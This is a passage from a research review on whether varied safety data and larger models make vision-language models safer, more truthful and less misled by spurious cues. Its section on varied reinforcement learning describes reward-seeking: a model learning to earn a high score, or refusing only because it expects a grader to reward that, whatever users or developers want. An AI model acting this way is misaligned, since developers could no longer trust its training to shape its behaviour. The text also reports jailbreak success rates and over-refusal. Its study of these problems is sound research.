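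The best combination tested, RESA-R, used the FARE-CLIP encoder and the 2,000 VLGuard examples with written reasoning. It scored 69.7 overall, the highest of any open model in MultiTrust-X, ahead of Phi-3.5-Vision at 66.3. But its truthfulness averaged only 37.2, 14 points below the model it started from. The original model would be a better choice for describing photographs accurately, even though it scored only 48.5 overall.

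### Whether the safety data needs variety

Supporters of diversity can fairly reply that safety training works through data, so the two aren't rival explanations. VLGuard changed the model's behaviour with 2,000 well-chosen images, without extra parameters or a new design. But this shows only that the right examples help, and a narrow set might work as well as a diverse one.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this more directly than most, by changing the sources of SPA-VL's answers while keeping the training set at about 10,000 examples. The table gives the attack success rates after DPO training.

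| Models that supplied the answers | Plain harmful text | The same, with a phrase that presses for agreement | Mostly image-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three safest | 32.5% | 65.4% | 9.7% |
| Five relatively safe ones | 14.8% | 35.0% | 6.6% |
| The five least safe | 9.0% | 60.8% | 6.7% |
| All 12 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.5% |

Using all 12 models gave by far the best protection for the same amount of data. Varied answers may teach a more general rule, or they may provide a clearer contrast between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. If both answers come from very safe models, the rejected one may be nearly as good as the preferred one, and the model being trained learns little about what to avoid. If both come from the least safe models, neither may be good. A full test of variety would keep this contrast constant while changing the number of source models.

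Varying the questions had a smaller effect. SPA-VL contains easy questions, hard questions and hard statements. A model trained on a mixture of all three let through 2.5% of the mostly image-based attacks, compared with 3.7% to 3.9% for models trained on only one kind. Against requests with the added phrase, training on hard statements alone did slightly better than training on the mixture (5.0% versus 6.5%).

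The case for mixing question types is weak because the paper's figures for plain harmful text conflict. The mixture let through 0.6% in this experiment, but 5.8% in a separate test of dataset size that also used about 10,000 examples and DPO. The higher figure would make the mixture worse than any of the three types alone, which let through 2.1% to 3.9%.

The number of training examples mattered, up to a point. With 100 examples, the DPO-trained model gave unsafe answers to 43.4% of the 265 test questions. The figure fell to 26.0% with 1,000 examples, 1.9% with 5,000 and 0.4% with 10,000. Beyond that, there was almost no room for improvement on this test, although protection against the added phrase kept improving up to 30,000 examples. A developer with only 1,000 examples would probably benefit more from collecting several thousand others than from balancing the question types.

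Zong and colleagues found encouraging evidence that safety training generalizes across harm categories. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 VLGuard images after removing everything related to privacy, and the model still refused all the harmful privacy-related images in the test. However, they held out only one category, and its images may have had something in common with those in the other categories.

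Safety training generalized much less well from text to images. Zong and colleagues trained the same model on a text-only safety dataset, again with 5,000 ordinary examples. It then refused every plain harmful request in text, but still complied with 87.0% of those presented as images of text, down from 90.4%. After training on VLGuard, it complied with none. The safety data had to include images, much as CLIP's training data had to include renditions before it could classify them well. Varying the form of the requests may matter more here than covering more forbidden topics.

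Narrow safety data can also teach a shortcut. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, found that biases in supervised safety datasets link superficial patterns in a request's wording to refusal. A model that learns this spurious correlation refuses harmless requests containing the pattern, and an attacker can sometimes get past it by changing a single word. VLGuard's paired requests discourage a model from deciding based on the image alone, because the same image appears with both a refusal and a helpful answer, but they do not prevent it from relying on the wording.

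This finding is the best argument for variety within safety data. If harmful and harmless requests came in the same range of wordings, a model could not use wording to distinguish them. *Safety Mirage* recommends a different remedy, machine unlearning, which is meant to remove harmful knowledge from the model without examples labelled safe or unsafe. In its experiments, unlearning improved resistance to jailbreaks and reduced over-refusal while preserving performance on standard visual questions.

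The ordinary examples need to suit the model as well. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained two models on VLGuard and 5,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's training data. LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed helpful, but InternVL2-8B became over-defensive and noticeably less helpful. The paper attributes LLaVA's better result to the match between these examples and its original training data.

### Varied reinforcement learning and reward-seeking

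Variety may bring its own risk when developers use reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a well-known example of a system that learned the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Researchers rewarded it for collecting a coin always placed at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

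Varying the training by moving the coin around would break that shortcut. But however varied the tasks are, they all have the reward in common. A model could learn what researchers call reward-seeking, which means working out what will earn a high score and doing that, whether or not it is what the user or developer wants.

Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 100,000 training attempts. If these are split evenly among ten kinds of task, a habit that is useful for only one kind gets 10,000 chances to earn a reward. With 1,000 kinds, it gets only 100. In both cases, reward-seeking could earn a reward in all 100,000 attempts, so greater variety gives it an advantage over narrower habits. The argument depends on the model applying what it learns about seeking reward in one task to the others.

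*Physics of RL* studies this idea in a simple mathematical model. In the model, enough variety in the tasks can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it is rare at first. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a more general framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied reinforcement learning favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. They tested the framework on several reinforcement learning setups, but this prediction remains theoretical and is not a result about multimodal models.

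If the prediction holds for safety training, a model might refuse a harmful request because it expects a grader to reward refusal, and behave differently when it expects a different grader. The VLGuard and SPA-VL results can't show whether this happens, because VLGuard involves no reinforcement learning and SPA-VL's PPO training did not vary the range of tasks.

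## Whether larger models hallucinate less

The best evidence so far that scale helps is on truthfulness, which safety training did little to improve. On *VMDT*'s multiple-choice video questions, a tenfold increase in model size raised accuracy by about 11 points. Tests with other kinds of questions show a smaller benefit from size, or none, and in some model families the larger models do worse. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers count hallucinations.

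### Two ways to count

A closed question offers a fixed set of answers. POPE, a widely used test, includes questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" for both present and absent objects. A model that always answers "yes" gets every present object right and every absent one wrong, so it helps to look at the two kinds of question separately. Closed questions are easy to score, but they only cover objects that the researchers thought to ask about.

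The alternative is to let the model describe the image freely and check what it wrote. The CHAIR measure compares the objects a model mentions with a list of the objects in the image:

CHAIR = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

A model could get a perfect hallucination score by mentioning only one obvious object. Researchers therefore often report coverage too, the share of objects in the image that the model mentions.

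The length of free descriptions also affects how many errors they contain. If a larger model makes twice as many claims as a smaller one, and each claim has the same 10% chance of being wrong, the larger model will make twice as many errors on average.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per description | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong claims per description | 1 | 2 |
| Correct claims per description | 9 | 18 |
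| Share of claims that are wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Descriptions with at least one error | 65% | 88% |

(The last row is 1 − 0.9ⁿ for n claims, assuming independent errors.) The two models are equally truthful per claim, but the larger one makes twice as many errors per description, though it is also twice as informative. The rate per claim matters to someone who acts on a single detail, but someone who needs the whole description to be correct should look at the rate per description.

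Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* that scoring whole answers made wordy models such as Gemini look worse than checking each claim did.

The UniHall test set has 2,170 questions, some yes-or-no and some open. LLaVA-1.6's overall hallucination rate barely changed with size: 45.2% at 7 billion parameters, 45.9% at 13 billion and 47.3% at 34 billion. The rate rose on yes-or-no questions, from 21.3% to 25.6% and then 31.9%, but fell on open questions, from 62.1% to 60.3% and then 58.2%. The 34B model uses a different language model from the other two, so size may not be the only cause.

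Older models also show little effect of size on closed questions. *NoLan* (2026) compared the 7B and 13B versions of InstructBLIP on POPE, and in one setting they scored 78.36 and 78.35.

### Objects behind a black patch

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, made a harder version of POPE called POPEv2. They took 500 photographs from the training portion of MS-COCO, a dataset that developers commonly use to train multimodal models, and made a copy of each with one object covered by a black rectangle. The covered objects filled between 5% and 25% of the image, and human annotators checked that they were no longer visible. The researchers then asked models whether the object was there, once for the original and once for the masked copy.

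| Model | Correct "yes", original image | Correct "no", masked image | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% | 72.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4% | 51.0% | 72.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 66.2% | 79.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 94.4% | 65.8% | 80.1% |
| InternVL2-4B | 89.4% | 64.4% | 76.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 64.2% | 74.5% |
| InternVL2-26B | 87.0% | 65.2% | 76.1% |
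| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Size made almost no difference in three of the four families. In the fourth, Qwen2-VL, performance was much worse at the larger size. The 72B model hallucinated the hidden object in more than a third of the masked images, compared with about 6% for the 2B model.

Li, Zhou and colleagues concluded that better visual input matters more than a larger language model. Their main evidence is that LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which divides an image into a grid to process it in more detail, beat LLaVA-1.5-13B by almost 7 points. That is a much bigger gain than either LLaVA family got from extra parameters. However, LLaVA-NeXT also changed the training data. A version of LLaVA-1.5-13B with a second vision encoder scored 71.3%, slightly below the standard version. All three Qwen2-VL models can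 process images at varying resolutions, so that feature can't explain the 12-point gap between the smallest and the largest.

Another of their experiments suggests that poor vision is not the main problem. They trained simple classifiers to detect a dog from the internal features of LLaVA-1.5-7B, then tested them on 177 images in which a black patch hid the dog. The classifiers were right at least 94.9% of the time whichever layer's features they used, while the model's own answers were right 80.8% of the time. The information that the dog was missing had reached the language model, which often failed to use it. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to the last layer, which turns features into words. For a photograph of a remote control, that layer gave high scores to "TV" and "laptop", although neither was in the picture.

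They then retrained only this layer, about 2% of the parameters, to make the model's own hallucinated phrases less likely. Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy on masked images rose from 64.2% to 90.4%, but its rate of correct "yes" answers on the originals fell from 94.6% to about 85% (calculated from the published scores). Overall accuracy still rose by about 8 points, with no extra parameters or new images.

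It is unclear why the larger Qwen2-VL models did worse. A larger language model may have learned more about which things usually appear together, and a lead running into a black rectangle does suggest a dog. A person might also answer "yes, behind the box". POPEv2 is therefore a good test of whether a model ignores context when it should, but it doesn't reliably show how often models invent things in ordinary photographs.

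The decline disappeared when the same models described ordinary images freely. The share of Qwen2-VL's descriptions that mentioned an absent object was 18.0% for the 2B model, 15.7% for the 7B and 15.4% for the 72B. LLaVA-1.5 also improved with size, from 46.7% to 44.7%, while LLaVA-NeXT got worse, from 17.7% to 19.7%. These differences are small, but Qwen2-VL improved with size here, whereas it got worse with size on masked images.

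### Errors in a conversation

People rarely ask a model for one description and stop. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, tested models in conversations about an image. Their framework, CEDI, starts from a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in the image with their attributes and relations. An examiner, usually GPT-4o, invents a user with a goal, such as a visually impaired person looking for the restroom in a restaurant. It then picks relevant objects from the list and asks about them one by one, choosing among four types of question:

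- **Regular** questions ask about something visible.
- **Follow-up** questions return to an earlier answer and ask the model to confirm or clarify it.
- **Adversarial** questions ask about something plausible but absent.
- **Unanswerable** questions assume something false. For example, the examiner asks what the man is using to eat the cake when there is no man.

The models hallucinated more in conversations than in captions. Human annotators found a hallucination in 18.3% of the sentences in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions and 38.3% of those in its CEDI conversations. For InternVL3-8B, the figures were 15.0% and 26.6%. Most automatic measures still showed more hallucination in conversations after the team removed the adversarial and unanswerable questions, so those questions explain only part of the difference.

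Including earlier turns in the context made the models' later answers worse. Without those turns, about 21% to 25% of the objects the models mentioned after the first few turns were absent from the image. With them, the rate rose to between 30% and 32% within the first third of the conversation and stayed near 30%. The models also covered less of the image because they repeated and elaborated on their earlier claims.

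Li, Wang and colleagues used 200 images to compare hallucination across model sizes in three families. InternVL2.5 (1 billion to 26 billion parameters) and LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion and 13 billion) hallucinated about equally at every size or slightly less as they grew. Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated substantially more at larger sizes, and its 32B version did worst on three of the measures, behind both the 7B and the 72B.

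Their explanation is that larger models may describe more without becoming more faithful. This fits one of the three measures, which counts the edits needed to turn the model's account into the true scene graph and so grows with every extra wrong claim. But another, CHAIR, is a proportion. In the worked example above, doubling the number of claims left the proportion of wrong ones at 10%, so longer answers alone should not have raised CHAIR.

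The larger Qwen2.5-VL models may have made more errors per object, or they may have described real details that were missing from the scene graph, which CHAIR would count as hallucinations. The second possibility is a serious concern because CHAIR agreed poorly with human judgement. Across 50 images for each of four models, its correlation with the number of hallucinations that people found ranged from −0.32 to 0.04. The best automatic measure reached only 0.22 to 0.33. Human annotators labelled descriptions only from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they could not confirm the trend with size.

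CEDI also tested four remedies for hallucination, each against the model it started from:

| Remedy | Starting model | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| OPERA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Changes how the model chooses words as it answers |
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Preference training with feedback from an AI system |
| REVERSE | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Checks the answer as the model writes it and tries again where needed |
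| Sentinel | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Intervenes early, at the level of single sentences |

Only RLAIF-V consistently reduced hallucination. The other three hallucinated about as much as the original models or more, although all four had improved scores on single-turn tests. The human annotators confirmed this for OPERA, finding hallucinations in 48.9% of its sentences, compared with 38.3% for plain LLaVA-1.5-7B. In MultiTrust-X, however, RLAIF-V made the same model easier to mislead.

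### What captions leave out

Some errors may persist because the training data lacks the information that would correct them. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studies reporting bias, the tendency of people to leave out what they find obvious or unimportant. Someone who posts a photograph from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to write that 37 people are standing behind a field. Such captions give a model few examples of counting people or saying where they stand. More captions written in the same way would leave out the same information.

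Kamath and colleagues used theories of how people communicate to predict four gaps in training data: position (left of, under), counting, negation (what is absent) and time (before or after an event). They searched training datasets for words of each kind, then read samples by hand to remove false matches such as "jeans under $25". In LAION's 2 billion captions, each kind except counting appeared in 0.2% of captions or fewer, while the word "black" appeared in 3.2%.

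They then tested models on multiple-choice questions about each skill. People scored 100% on all four.

| Skill | LAION captions that use it | Guessing | CLIP, smallest → largest | LLaVA-1.5, 7B → 13B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 25% | 30.6% → 28.4% | 37.6% → 61.7% | 98.3% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 11% | 43.4% → 59.0% | 47.3% → 48.9% | 85.8% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 25% | 11.5% → 12.7% | 33.4% → 28.4% | 56.1% |
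| Before or after | 0.2% | 50% | 58.5% → 52.0% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 84.0% |

CLIP does worse than chance on negation because it ignores the word "not". Shown a brown dog, it tends to choose the caption "a dog that is not brown" over a correct one such as "a dog that is not black".

Kamath and colleagues drew scaling curves from 32 CLIP models that differed in size, number of training images and length of training. Errors on ImageNet classification fall steeply as computation grows, but errors on position and time did not fall at all. The error rate on negation fell very slightly and was still around 87%. Counting improved, but at that rate CLIP would need several orders of magnitude more computation to match people. The pattern was the same when they looked at model size and data size separately.

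The title's claim that scale can't overcome the problem is well supported for CLIP on three of the four skills, but less well supported for full multimodal models. LLaVA-1.5 gained 24 points on position from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters. CLIP is also limited by its training, which only requires matching each image to its caption within a batch. The main objects are usually enough for that, so CLIP can ignore a phrase like "left of the cat" even when the caption includes it. A language model that has to predict every word of a caption can't ignore such phrases as easily.

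Qwen2-VL-7B scored 98.3% on position, so a model doesn't have to be large to learn this skill. Its developers have not published the training data, so we can't tell why it did so well. But Molmo-7B-D's data is public, and its annotators were told to mention positions and counts. It scored 87.6% on position and 83.8% on counting, far above the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B.

Kamath and colleagues tested the effect of instructions directly by asking people to caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets were based on existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth to request all four kinds of information. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

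| Instructions | Position | Counting | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| PixMo (part of Molmo's data) | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
| Written to request all four | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

Annotators mostly wrote only what the instructions asked for, and requiring longer captions did not fill all the gaps. When they had to write at least 50 words under the MS-COCO instructions, the share of captions with positions and counts roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions contained a negation or a before-or-after statement.

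It is less certain whether such captions improve a model. The team lacked the resources to collect them at the scale of a pretraining dataset, so they ran a small test with counting. Training LLaVA-1.5-13B further on about 26,000 ordinary examples raised its counting accuracy by 0.9 points. Using the same number of examples, 39% of which involved counting, raised it by 4.6 points, so the content made the difference. But the counting examples came from an existing dataset of counting questions, not from captions written under the new instructions, and the 4.6-point gain amounts to about 23 more correct answers on 507 test images.

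More diverse training data helps only if it supplies the information that is missing. The result hardest to reconcile with the argument for diversity comes from a CLIP model whose training data also included captions translated from other languages. It did worse than the English-only model on position, counting and time, and only 4 points better on negation. The counting comparison unfairly favored the English-only model, because the test images came from its training data. Even so, adding captions from more languages did not supply the missing information, presumably because speakers of those languages find the same things too obvious to mention.

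Reporting bias could also help explain why models answer "yes" when asked about objects that aren't in an image. If captions rarely mention what is absent, the training data contains few examples in which "no" is the correct answer. Kamath and colleagues did not test this connection, and Qwen2-VL-2B's good results on masked images suggest that reporting bias is not the full explanation.

Training data can lack whole combinations as well as captions. Uselis and colleagues found such gaps in LAION-400M, and filling them requires new images. In *See Different, Think Better*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to change one element of a photograph, for example moving a herd of zebras from grass to a sandy desert. They trained three models further on 5,051 such images and 1,719 originals, and reported less hallucination. The new combinations may explain the improvement, but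 the team also wrote many of the training questions to target errors in each model's own descriptions, which could have helped without any new images.

### A size ladder from 2026

Most of the models above date from 2023 to 2025. The Qwen team released a newer open family, Qwen3.5, in February 2026, having trained it on images and text together from an early stage. The table gives its scores on HallusionBench, which uses control pairs such as the same question about an original figure and an edited one, and on VideoMME, a general test of video understanding. All the models reasoned before answering.

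| Model | Total parameters | Parameters active per token | HallusionBench | VideoMME, no subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion | 53.1 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 2 billion | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 65.0 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | 69.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 70.0 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 67.9 | 82.5 |
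| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 67.6 | 83.9 |

Up to 9 billion parameters, larger models did much better on both the hallucination test and the video understanding test. Beyond that, hallucination scores stopped improving, and the largest model in the table scored 1.7 points lower than the 9B model. Video understanding scores rose another 5.5 points over the same range.

The two largest models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which complicates the comparison. If only active parameters matter, the 122B model is about the same size as the 9B model, and similar hallucination scores would be expected. But the 27B model uses all its parameters, three times as many as the 9B model, and scored only 0.7 points better.

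Qwen3-VL, the 2025 family, levelled off in much the same way, scoring 54.9 at 2 billion parameters, 64.1 at 4 billion, 66.0 at 30 billion and 66.7 at 235 billion. The newer 9B model therefore beat an older one with 26 times as many parameters. Qwen changed the architecture, training data and reinforcement learning between the two families, so the gain has no single explanation, but extra parameters can't explain it.

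Reasoning before answering also helped the smallest models, raising the 0.8B model's hallucination score by 6.4 points and the 2B model's by 6.7. Both gains were larger than the gain from increasing the model's size from 0.8 billion to 2 billion parameters. On UniHall, however, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated slightly more than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B (32.7% against 29.8%). They suspect that long reasoning gives a model more opportunities to add unsupported claims.

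### Why the tests disagree

The choice of models does not fully explain the conflict, because InternVL2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL appear in both *VMDT* and CEDI. On *VMDT*'s multiple-choice questions, both families improved clearly with size. In CEDI's conversations, InternVL2.5 stayed about the same or improved slightly as size increased, while Qwen2.5-VL got worse. The Qwen2.5-VL models ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters in both evaluations.

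Response length can explain part of this disagreement. If the larger model in the worked example got 7% of its claims wrong and the smaller one still got 10% wrong, the larger model would score higher on multiple-choice questions, where every model gives one answer per question. But in a free description, the larger model makes 20 claims and the smaller one makes 10, so the larger model would average 1.4 false statements compared with 1, despite being better at perception.

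Context probably explains some of the remaining differences between tests. Knowing what usually appears together helps a model answer most questions about ordinary scenes but misleads it when someone has removed an expected object. A larger model with stronger expectations could therefore do better on ordinary scenes and worse on altered ones. When captions almost entirely omit a kind of information, such as negation, a larger model still has little to learn it from. Its average score across many skills can improve while that gap remains.

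None of these studies varied model size while holding the amount of output constant. A fair test could ask every model in a family for the same number of claims about each image and have people check them against the image itself, so that real details missing from a reference list don't count as errors. That would show whether larger Qwen2.5-VL models are really less truthful or only give longer answers. It is also unknown whether HallusionBench scores level off because of a limit in larger models or in the test. In Qwen's figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 59.9 and GPT-5 mini scores 63.2, both below the 4B model in the table, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable in general use. This is a reason to doubt that a difference of a few points on this benchmark reveals much about how often current models hallucinate.

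## Whether larger models rely less on misleading cues and stereotypes

A model can misjudge what kind of car it sees or what job a person does because it expects certain things to appear together. Such expectations may also have misled the larger Qwen2-VL models about hidden objects. Larger vision encoders handle unusual backgrounds better, but they have no reliable advantage when two cues are misleading at once. For stereotypes, the source of the training data predicts a model's behaviour better than the model's size does. But the studies behind these findings did not measure how diverse the data was, so they are stronger evidence that data matters than that diversity matters.

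### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a misleading cue, because the cue is usually right. UrbanCars is a set of artificial images designed to expose the problem. Each one shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object nearby. The car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. The background is also urban or country, and so is the second object (a traffic light or a cow, for example). This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups of images. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on whichever group it does worst:

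worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups of (correct answers in the group / images in the group)

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that each cue matches the car in 95% of the training images, independently of the other cue. Both cues therefore match the car in about 90% of the 8,000 images, and both conflict with it in 0.25%, or about 20 images. A model can get most of the training images right using the cues alone.

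*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on this set normally and then with a method for reducing reliance on the cues in a hand-written list.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With the mitigation method |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of cues as in training | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| Background conflicts with the car | 90.2% | 96.8% |
| Second object conflicts with the car | 88.4% | 95.2% |
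| Both conflict with the car | 37.1% | 97.8% |
| Worst of the eight groups | 20.0% | 94.1% |

The 37.1% is an average over urban and country cars, and the worse group scored 20.0%. Both versions of the classifier have the same number of parameters, so a network of this size can learn to ignore both cues if training discourages it from using them.

### A survey of 194 encoders

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 released CLIP-type models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The models chose between captions such as "a photo of a sedan car" and "a photo of a pickup car". They had no special training on UrbanCars, so any misleading associations came from their original training data, most of it from the web.

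The survey also used ImageNet and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task is to decide whether a person is blonde, and gender is the misleading cue because few of the men are blonde. The first two rows of the table give rank correlations.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group (one cue) | UrbanCars worst group (two cues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
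| Correlation with data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger encoder, other recorded factors equal | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |
| Comparisons in which accuracy rose / fell | 25 / 1 | 10 / 16 | 12 / 13 |

The last two rows come from 11 sets of models. Models in each set share a family, a training dataset, an image resolution and a patch size (the size of the squares into which the encoder divides an image). Sarridis and colleagues concluded that using larger models stops helping as the misleading cues become more complex, while using more training data continues to help.

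These results give little evidence that increasing model size does harm. The UrbanCars comparisons split almost evenly between gains and losses, and the average loss comes entirely from the SigLIP and SigLIP2 families, which Google trained on its WebLI dataset. The nine comparisons in those families average −14.9 points, while the other 17 average about +1.5.

Individual results also vary widely. Among four encoders trained on LAION-2B, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, in order of increasing size. For two encoders trained on MetaCLIP2 data, switching to versions that take larger images raised the smaller encoder's score by 31 points and lowered the larger one's by 21. Sampling error probably can't explain differences this large. Almost all the scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 test images per group, and sampling error with that many images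 would usually be a few points.

A more likely cause is that worst-group accuracy also penalises a general preference for one answer. Suppose a model correctly identifies 95% of urban cars and 45% of country cars, regardless of the background or the second object. Its worst-group accuracy is 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing, even though neither cue affects it. The captions can create such a preference. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 differently worded captions, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak but statistically significant with 194 models. The correlation with data size rose to 0.49.

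Their breakdown by type of conflict is more informative:

| Images | Correlation with number of parameters | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Second object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

A preference for one answer would affect all four rows, so it is unlikely to explain why the values in the first column fall. Larger encoders seem to handle misleading backgrounds well but improve much less when another object misleads them.

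### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Tests on real photographs support the finding about backgrounds. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected about 13,000 animal photographs and sorted them by background. For each of 45 animals, they chose one background on which a CLIP model did well and another on which it did badly. The model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow, for example, and 71% of those on grass.

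Their test, CounterAnimal, includes what appear to be the same four LAION-2B encoders as the UrbanCars survey, which allows a direct comparison:

| Encoder, smallest to largest | UrbanCars, worst group | Animals, easy background | Animals, hard background | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 72.8% | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points |
| H | 48.8% | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 points |
| g | 70.0% | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 points |
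| bigG | 78.4% | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points |

The H encoder did much worse than L on UrbanCars but clearly better on animals. As encoder size increased, accuracy rose by almost 11 points on hard backgrounds, twice the gain on easy ones, so general improvement doesn't fully explain the gain on hard backgrounds. This agrees with the UrbanCars breakdown, where size still helped when only the background conflicted.

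Data size made less difference on this test than in the survey. The L encoder lost 17.6 points when trained on LAION-400M and 16.0 when trained on LAION-2B, which is five times larger. The choice of dataset mattered more, as the same encoder lost only 9.4 points when trained on DataComp-1B, which was filtered for quality. That was a smaller loss than that of bigG, a much larger encoder trained on more images.

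The test may be biased in DataComp's favor, however. Wang, Lin and colleagues chose the backgrounds by looking for failures in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. Other models trained on LAION data probably share more of those failures than models trained on a different collection.

### What the gains from curation consist of

Sarridis and colleagues credit curation with improving UrbanCars accuracy by up to 25 points. That figure is the gap in average worst-group accuracy between models trained on DFNDR-2B (78.7%) and models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B (54.1%), a dataset of similar size. There are three reasons to doubt that curation explains the whole gap.

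The two groups contain different kinds of encoder. DFNDR-2B comes from the MobileCLIP2 project, whose models have their own design and training method, while the CommonCrawl models in the matched comparisons are standard CLIP encoders. DFNDR-2B also combines filtering with a step called dataset reinforcement. Models trained on DFN-2B, which uses filtering alone, averaged only 62.8%.

The "unfiltered" dataset may also be curated. Hugging Face's model page *MetaCLIP model, huge-sized version, patch resolution 14* describes a model trained on 2.5 billion examples from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. MetaCLIP's developers select and balance their data. If these are the models in the survey's CommonCrawl group, the 25-point gap is between two curated datasets.

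DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B make a better comparison, because the first was filtered from the same kind of pool as the second. Models trained on either dataset averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, models trained on the filtered data did much better, averaging 81.1% compared with 52.7%. But the two datasets' averages also cover different mixes of encoders, so neither result shows the effect of filtering alone.

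The effect of data size is easier to see within CommonPool, which comes in four sizes. Average worst-group accuracy was 21.2% with 13 million examples, 40.7% with 128 million, 62.0% with 1 billion and 60.8% with 12.8 billion. Accuracy rose sharply up to about a billion examples and did not improve after that. Current models train on far more than a billion examples, so the 0.41 correlation is a poor reason to expect further gains from adding data.

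The survey recorded the size of each model's training data and whether it was curated, but not how varied it was. Training on more languages shows no clear benefit. Models trained on the multilingual MetaCLIP2 data averaged 49.7%, among the lowest scores for a dataset of that size, and those trained on WebLI, which covers 109 languages, averaged 63.2%. This is not surprising, since a dataset with captions in more languages does not necessarily include more images of pickups on city streets. For UrbanCars, the relevant diversity is in the combinations of cars, backgrounds and objects, which the survey did not count.

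### Misleading cues in full multimodal models

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues presented a test of full multimodal models. They started with 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors caused by a misleading cue. For example, a person holding an umbrella in sunshine can lead a model to answer that it is raining. To check each cue, they generated images with and without it, and kept the question only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the cue. This left 124 questions, each with a different cue and ten more generated images.

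| Model | Original misleading questions | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 25.3% | 29.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 31.5% | 36.7% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 33.1% | 45.0% | 80.7% |

On the original misleading questions, all four models scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The larger Llama model scored about 6 points higher than the smaller one on both misleading and ordinary questions, so misleading cues reduced its accuracy about as much as they reduced the smaller model's. The larger Qwen model gained slightly more on the generated images than on ordinary questions, but lost 2 points on the original misleading ones.

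Training on examples had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on generated images for about 70% of the cues and tested it on cues it had not seen. Its accuracy on the original misleading questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Training it on ordinary questions instead left its accuracy at 34.4%, so the gain came from the content of the examples.

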